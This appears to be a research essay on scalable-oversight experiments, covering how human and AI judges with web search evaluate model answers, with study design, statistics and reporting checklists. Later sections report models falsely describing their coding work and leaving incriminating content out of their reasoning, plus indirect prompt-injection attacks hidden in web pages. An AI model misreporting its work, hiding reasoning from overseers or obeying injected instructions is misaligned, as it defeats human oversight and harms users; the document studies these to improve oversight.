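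In the study by Recchia and colleagues, the ten people in the search-only group gave 480 answers. If they had been equally able and their answers independent, the standard deviation of their scores would have been about six percentage points. It was 12, so their average score was about as precise as one based on 140 independent answers. This estimate is rough because it comes from only ten people.

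To account for this, researchers multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of questions per judge and *ρ* is the correlation between answers by the same judge. The figures for those ten people imply a *ρ* of about 0.05. With ten questions per judge, the multiplier is 1.45, so detecting a difference between 77% and 85% would take about 54 judges per group instead of 37.

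Researchers can avoid the problem by using each judge only once. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* did this so that one debate could not influence a judge's response to the next. But recruiting and training hundreds of judges to answer one question each is expensive, especially when each question takes 20 minutes of research.

#### Repeated questions

Questions can vary even more than judges. In a statistical model that Recchia and colleagues fitted to their main experiment, the standard deviation between questions was about three times that between participants (0.85 versus 0.29 on the log-odds scale).

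Giving every group the same questions removes differences in difficulty from the comparison, but it does not help if the protocol works better on some questions than on others. If the protocol's benefit varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, a study would need about 49 questions to detect an average benefit of 8 points that also applies to new questions, even with an unlimited number of judges. Hiring more judges for the same 12 questions would only give a more precise estimate of the benefit on those 12.

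Measuring how well judges catch errors takes even more data, because only the model's wrong answers count. To detect a rise in the share of errors caught from 40% to 60%, each group needs about 95 judgments of wrong answers. If the model is right 75% of the time, each group needs about 380 judgments in total. Researchers could include more questions that the model gets wrong, but they would have to tell judges honestly how reliable the model is, which might make the judges more suspicious.

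To choose a sample size, a team can simulate the experiment many times with plausible differences between judges, questions and effects. Recchia and colleagues used simulation to choose a sample of 106 people, which they estimated would give them a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of four correct answers out of 48. That calculation did not include their ten-person search-only group.

### What search logs add

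A crossed experiment shows how much each condition changes judges' scores. To find out what judges did with the web, researchers also need to record the judges' queries and the pages they opened. They can then classify each query by comparing it with the question and the model's output.

| Query | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Lojban word for cry" | Answer lookup | It uses only the question |
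| "krixa scream" | Claim checking | It tests the model's statement that *krixa* means to scream |
| "parol evidence rule" | Answer lookup with a borrowed term | The model supplied the term, but the query does not test a claim |
| "lojban klaku krixa" | Unclear | Both words appear in the question and in the model's answer |

Some queries will remain unclear, and researchers should report how many instead of forcing them into a category. Letting judges search for a few minutes before they see the model's answer can help, since those early queries cannot be checks of its claims. But this also changes the experiment, because a judge who has already found the answer has less reason to evaluate the model.

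At least two people should classify a sample of queries independently, without knowing whether the judge's final answer was right. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), three researchers labelled AI systems' searches from 30 prompts and measured how often they agreed. They then used these labels to check an AI system that did the same labelling.

A simple agreement rate can make the labels look more reliable than they are. If two people each call 80% of queries lookups, they will agree 68% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. Agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of only 0.53.

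Recording queries and web addresses directly is much easier than recovering them from video. Recchia and colleagues first wrote software to turn screen recordings into a list of events and tested it on three 20-minute videos. The software found only 24% to 30% of the real events, and most of the events it listed were wrong. Their second version, which produced the text they used for training, was more reliable but less detailed.

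#### Recording beliefs three times

Judges should state their beliefs before they see the model's answer, after they read it, and after they search, as in the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues. A judge whose belief goes from 50% to 80% after reading the answer, and then to 82% after searching, was persuaded mostly by the model's answer. If the belief instead goes from 50% to 55% and then to 90%, the judge learned more from the web.

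Recchia and colleagues also asked participants to move the slider during their research whenever they learned something that made them substantially more or less sure. The recordings therefore show when a person's confidence changed and which page they had just read. A researcher could use these moments to compare the effect of checking a claim with the effect of finding the answer.

Stating a belief early may affect the result, because people can become reluctant to change an opinion they have put on record. To test this, researchers can ask a random subset of each group for only a final answer. If that subset scores about the same as the rest, the extra questions probably had little effect.

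#### Why searchers and non-searchers are not comparable

Using logs to compare judges who searched with judges who did not can give the wrong answer, even about the direction of an effect.

Suppose half the questions are hard and half are easy. Searching raises accuracy from 40% to 60% on hard questions and from 90% to 95% on easy ones. Judges search on 80% of hard questions and 20% of easy ones. They are then right 67% of the time when they search and 80% when they don't. Searching appears to lower accuracy by 13 points, although it raises accuracy on both kinds of question.

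Comparing judges who check claims with judges who look up answers has the same problem. Judges who check claims may be more careful in general, or they may check claims only after failing to find the answer. To learn whether claim checking helps, researchers would have to assign it at random, for example by giving some judges search results about the model's main claims and others search results for the question itself.

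The main analysis should therefore compare judges by the access they were given, whether or not they used it. Trial researchers call this **intention-to-treat** analysis. This matters because many people given a search tool make little use of it. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) studied how people research health questions with search engines and AI helpers, and only 166 of its 261 participants (64%) opened a search result.

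If web access raises average accuracy by 16 points and 64% of judges use it, we can estimate a gain of 25 points among those who use it (16 ÷ 0.64). This assumes that access has no effect on judges who don't use it and that nobody in the offline group searches. Opening a result is a poor definition of use, because a judge can read the answer in the extracts on the results page.

### What to report

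Published human scores often lack the detail needed to interpret them. Kang and colleagues examined 101 papers that introduced tests of how well AI models answer questions about images. Just over half reported no human score. Another 28% gave a score but not the number of participants, and only one paper mentioned a time limit.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* requires reports on human baselines to state the number of participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, and any important differences between the human and AI tests. The standard covers benchmark tests rather than randomised experiments, but the same details matter for a search-only group. It refers readers to Wei and colleagues (2025) for guidance on human baselines and cites related work on the dangers of small samples.

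An oversight study should name the search engine, state whether AI-written answers appeared above the results, and describe what the software blocked or recorded. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, answer format and external tools when comparing their abilities. An oversight study may deliberately give the web groups tools that the model lacks, but researchers should test the model alone with the same tools it had when it advised the judges. Otherwise, the model's reference score will be misleading.

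Readers need to know the time limit, how long people actually spent, and whether researchers paid them by the hour, by the question or by the correct answer. If the terms change during the study, as they did between the two waves that Recchia and colleagues recruited, researchers should report the results for each period separately.

Researchers should write their rules for excluding participants before they collect data and report how many people each rule removed. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), an experiment on searching for live events, recruited 389 people. It excluded five who had no valid completion code, 12 who failed a quiz about the instructions, 12 who took less than a third of the median time, and 12 who took more than three times the median.

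A single time cut-off would be risky in a crossed experiment because judges who have only the question to read finish sooner. The rule could remove honest people from that group and careless ones from the others. Separate cut-offs for each group would be fairer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends repeating the analysis with the excluded people included. Its guidelines draw on established practice in medicine and psychology, but nobody has yet tested whether following the full set improves studies of AI.

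### Checklist

1. Measure each question's findability with judges who have the web and never see the model. Recruit a new search-only group for the main experiment.
2. Randomly assign judges to the four combinations of web and protocol, and rotate the questions through all four.
3. Test the model alone on the same questions, with the same tools.
4. Choose the main comparison in advance and calculate its sample size, allowing for repeated judges and questions.
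5. Report how often judges in each group accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones.
6. Report the protocol's effect at each level of findability.
7. Record beliefs before the model's answer, after it and after searching, and keep a log of queries and pages.
8. Publish the access rules, time, pay and exclusions for each group, along with any rule-breaking.

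## Do the results apply to real overseers, who do have the web?

People who check AI systems' answers for a living can usually search the web, and so can many of the AI judges that developers now use for the same work. Experiments that forbid searching don't represent these overseers. But allowing it may exclude the case that worries researchers more, in which the model has information that nobody has published.

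### The case for letting judges search

Real overseers can search the web, so an experiment that bans judges from doing so can make oversight look weaker than it is. In the debate about supersonic flight, for example, a judge could have settled the question by looking up Concorde.

Developers who use verdicts to train a model need them to be correct and care less about how the judge reached them. A correct label trains the model equally well whether the rater found it in an encyclopedia or reached it after an hour of cross-examination.

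If training penalises the false statements that judges catch, letting judges look things up may also discourage the model from making them, even if judges check only a few claims. If judges can never look anything up, the model could invent any fact that fits the rest of its argument without being penalised.

### The case for taking the web away

Skill with a search engine helps a judge much less on questions that no expert has answered, so a high score that depends on that skill predicts little about performance on those questions.

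Training can also leave a model with mostly errors that judges can't check on the web. Suppose a model makes 100 different errors, and the web contains the facts that would expose 80 of them. Judges catch 95% of those 80 and 10% of the other 20, for a total of 78. If training removes every error they catch, 22 remain, and the web can't expose 18 of them. At the same rates, judges would catch only about a quarter of the remaining errors, although a study of the original model would have found that they catch 78%.

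This is a good reason to avoid questions that a web page answers, but a weaker reason to ban the web. People who oversee a superhuman model will still have textbooks, databases and search engines, but no page with the answer. A judge who can search the web for help with a question that no page answers resembles them more than a judge who must answer a bar exam question from memory.

### What developers give their raters and AI judges

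OpenAI uses AI graders that check claims on the web. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one that looks for factual errors in answers to prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations. For public test questions, the o3 model lists the factual claims in an answer, then other instances of o3 look them up in batches of ten and mark each one true, false or unsure.

When people independently assessed claims from the ChatGPT answers, they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. The 75% is hard to interpret by itself, because if the people and the grader had each called 85% of the claims correct, they would have agreed on about 75% by chance. The people also assessed only claims that the grader had picked out, so the comparison could not reveal errors in claims the grader had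 overlooked.

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a different test, based on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The card reports whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one, but not what tools the grader had. Users can flag only errors they notice, so the test mostly covers errors that somebody could catch.

Google DeepMind also tested a web-searching AI rater in the study by Jain and colleagues. Human raters in that study could say they were unable to assess a sentence confidently, but the researchers scored that answer as wrong. In a real audit, that answer would be useful because someone else could then look at the sentence.

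Benchmarks often avoid the difficulty by storing the correct answers. In the search portion of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), the tested models all use the same search engine, and an AI rater compares each response with the stored answer. This makes grading easier, but the method only works for questions whose answers are already known.

### How much search helps an AI judge

In *SAGE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025) had three language models judge short factual answers with and without a search engine. With search, the judge made three queries per question, summarising the results and revising its query each time. The table gives averages over nine combinations of judge and answering model. Accuracy means agreement with GPT-4, which judged each answer by comparing it with a stored one.

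| Questions | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 82% | 84% |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 72% | 80% |
| Natural Questions (real search queries) | 64% | 71% |
| HotpotQA (facts from several pages) | 62% | 74% |
| FreshQA (including facts that change) | 64% | 80% |

Without search, the judges accepted too many wrong answers. Some of these contradicted what the same model had said when it answered the question itself.

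On AmbigQA, about half of the improvement came from answer lookup, which didn't use the answer the judge was supposed to evaluate. The researchers put the original question into a search engine once and showed the judge, GPT-4o-mini, the top three results. This raised its agreement with human raters (Cohen's kappa) from 0.38 to 0.65. The full procedure raised it to 0.91.

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) tested claim checking instead. The tool splits a long answer into separate facts and looks up each one. The judge then chooses the better of two answers, one of which contains errors planted by the researchers. With a simple prompt, the tool raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 63% to 81%. But a more detailed prompt that asked the model to write its own answer for comparison raised accuracy to 78% without any search,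 and adding the tool then gained only 2 points. A study with a badly prompted offline judge would have exaggerated the benefit of web search. Non-expert people chose the correct answer about 77% of the time, excluding ties.

Search did not help in *CaseFacts* (2026), where a model judged claims about US Supreme Court decisions. The model was right 60.0% of the time without search and 57.4% with it. The searches sometimes returned cases only loosely related to the claim.

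Judges also make mistakes when they have good evidence. Badshah and colleagues examined 100 cases in which their searching judge disagreed with most of the human raters:

- In 32, the judge had accurate evidence but misread it or reasoned badly from it.
- In 23, it misunderstood the question and searched for the wrong thing.
- In 15, the evidence was incomplete.
- In 13, the evidence was unclear and the judge invented support for its verdict.
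- In seven, it handled conflicting evidence badly.

These published categories cover only 90 of the 100 cases. People in the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues also misread evidence more often than they lacked it. The AI judges here are several generations old, and newer ones would probably reason better.

#### Letting the judge decline

An overseer does not have to rule on every answer. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) let an AI judge give a verdict only when its uncertainty was below a threshold, set using questions with known answers. If the judge was too uncertain, it searched the web for the original question and tried again. If it was still too uncertain, it gave no verdict.

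When the researchers allowed up to one wrong verdict in five, the small model Qwen3-8B could rule on 7% of the answers to Natural Questions written by another copy of itself without search, and 82% with it. When the much larger Llama 3.1 70B wrote the answers, search raised the share only from 22% to 47%. Most of the other judges could also rule on fewer of the larger model's answers to these questions, though the smallest judge could rule on more.

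Under a stricter limit of at most one wrong verdict in 20, no judge in any test could rule on more than 21% of the answers, even with search. Searching also made judges less certain in 14% to 29% of cases.

People can also benefit from declining to give a verdict when they are unsure. In the ordinary debates that Khan and colleagues ran with human judges and a hidden story, discarding every verdict with less than 75% confidence would have left verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those would have been correct. This didn't require a search engine, though the judges did have verified quotations.

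### Which experiments resemble which jobs

Checking a factual answer is the job that most resembles an experiment with open web search. A rater checking the date a model gave for a treaty can look it up, and there is no good reason to forbid that. Offline experiments are of little use for predicting how well such raters do.

**Reviewing a long research report** takes some lookup and some judgment. A reviewer can open the cited pages to see whether they support the report, and AI judges can do this well if someone tells them exactly what to check. In *Mind2Web 2* (2025), AI judges checked whether answers met a task's requirements and whether the cited pages supported them. People who reviewed the judges' decisions found 99% of them correct. But the researchers spent at least 1,000 hours preparing the 130 tasks, each with its own marking scheme, averaging about 50 items. They could write these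 schemes because they knew in advance what a good answer had to contain.

AI judges do much worse when they have to find the faults themselves. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), researchers planted faults in the logs and reports of AI research agents, then had judges score the original and faulty versions separately. The best judge scored the original higher in 45.7% of pairs with a reasoning fault, 54.5% with a fault in tool use and 47.5% with a fault in the final report. Ties counted as misses, so a score below 50% doesn't mean a judge did worse than guessing. The judges were especially bad at verifying evidence. A human reviewer with a browser might confirm every citation in a report and still miss that its conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence.

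**Judging a new program or proof** most resembles the experiments in which the judge sees the whole problem and no web page contains the answer. A judge can look up what a programming command does or when a known theorem applies, but not whether the new work is correct. It is more useful to run tests on the program, or to use software that checks every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language. Someone must still make sure that the tests cover the right cases, or that the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

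A critic can help with this work. Elasky and colleagues found that debate reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points in the three pairings where it helped. They suggest that before relying on a critic, developers test whether it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and whether the judge checks its claims. Developers could run both tests on judges with a browser.

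The web is almost useless for assessing a model's claim about its own behaviour, because no page records whether the model ran the tests it says it ran. To catch a false report, an overseer needs a record of what the model did. OpenAI measured such false reports in coding tasks chosen to elicit them, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

The debates about hidden stories are a rough match for this job, since the model has seen something the judge hasn't. But a real overseer can often ask for the log. Software can record the model's commands independently, but the model writes its own reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so an overseer who relies on that reasoning may miss more with Astra.

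### Search results that the debaters choose

Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to rest on evidence the judge can verify, such as quotations from trusted sources or experimental data. Without the tool that verified quotations in their experiment, a dishonest debater could have made up a different story in which the wrong answer was right.

A debater can quote a web page accurately even though the page is wrong, whereas the story was by definition right about its own plot. Debaters can also keep searching until they find a page that supports their side. Suppose one relevant page in 100 supports the wrong answer. A judge who reads three relevant pages at random has a 3% chance of seeing one that supports the wrong answer, while a debater who reads 200 has an 87% chance of finding one to quote.

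Judges should therefore give little weight to the fact that a debater found a supporting page. They should give more weight to whether the opponent can show that the page is wrong, out of date or quoted out of context. This depends on the honest debater choosing evidence well. When human judges picked the wrong answer in Khan and colleagues' debates, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer argued weakly, usually because of badly chosen quotations.

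Judges who see only the debaters' search results cannot look up the answer themselves, but a debater can still quote a page that states it. An overseer would welcome the quote, but a researcher would learn more about the debater's searching than about the judge's ability to evaluate arguments. If judges could also make a few searches of their own, they would find it easier to notice when a debater had selected one-sided results, but they could also look up some answers.

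Some true claims have no web page to support them, and Khan and colleagues point out that stronger models may know things that they cannot easily cite and that no tool can easily verify. A judge who believes only cited claims would reject this knowledge, even though scalable oversight is supposed to make it usable. Khan and colleagues also leave open how well debate works when the relevant evidence is a whole scientific literature instead of one short story.

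### When the web stops being an independent check

A search result is most useful when its errors are unrelated to the model's. Suppose a model chooses between two options and is right 75% of the time, and a web page is right 90% of the time whether or not the model is. If the page agrees with the model, the answer is 96% likely to be right. If the page repeats 60% of the model's errors instead of 10%, their agreement raises the probability to only 82%. If the page is a copy of the model's answer, the probability stays at 75%.

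A model and a web page can share an error because the model learned it from that page, or because a similar model wrote the page. The grader can also share errors with the model it grades. In the tests on public questions, OpenAI used o3 to grade several models, including o3 itself. When both the grader and the model had web access, they could also have relied on the same mistaken page, and the grader would then have marked the error as true.

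Badshah and colleagues acknowledge that their searching judge has no way to discount several sources that agree on a false or outdated claim. They did not measure how often this happened or how many of the pages were AI-written. Checking citations does not solve the problem, because a page can support a false statement.

The choice of search engine also affects how well a judge does. On AmbigQA, the judge's agreement with people was 0.91 with one engine, 0.85 with another and 0.70 with a third. Changes in search results over time mattered less in one test. Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches of one of their judges after about three months, and on average the two sets of results shared fewer than half of their combined pages. Error rates stayed within the chosen limits, and the share of answers that the judge could rule on changed by no more than about six percentage points. This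 is reassuring about ordinary turnover, but it does not show what would happen if many pages acquired the same error.

People can also plant material to influence an AI system. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other outside content that the system is likely to read. OpenAI reports testing its models against 1,810 of these attacks with Gray Swan, a company that develops them. When attackers had 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

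Those attacks tried to make a model do something harmful, such as leaking data. To mislead a judge about a fact, a believable page with a false statement may be enough, without any hidden instructions. A judge that reliably ignores hidden instructions could still believe the false statement, and so could a person with a browser.

### Which conclusions carry over

Judges who miss errors that a web page could expose will probably also miss errors that no page exposes, so failure with search usually suggests failure on harder tasks. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, judges grew more confident in wrong answers despite their research. Removing web access would be unlikely to make them better at oversight unless the search itself caused the failure, by leading them to misleading pages or using up time they needed to consider the arguments. A failure is also weak evidence about harder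 tasks if judges could already find almost every answer by searching.

When judges succeed with web search, the result doesn't show whether they could oversee tasks that search can't solve, unless the gain also appears on questions that a search-only group can't answer. For example, the AI judges that gained 16 points on FreshQA had help from current facts on the web, and they might gain nothing when judging a new proof.

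A protocol that works for judges who are banned from using the web should also work for overseers who have it, since they can do everything the offline judges did, though it will help them less on questions they can look up. If the protocol fails under the ban, it may still work for these overseers, because the failure may have been caused by a single fact that the judge could not check.

Guarantees about error rates generalize the least. The thresholds in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* limit errors only on new questions that resemble the ones the researchers used to set them. For a task that no expert can do, nobody has the correct answers needed to set a threshold, and a threshold set on trivia questions would not guarantee any error rate on that task.
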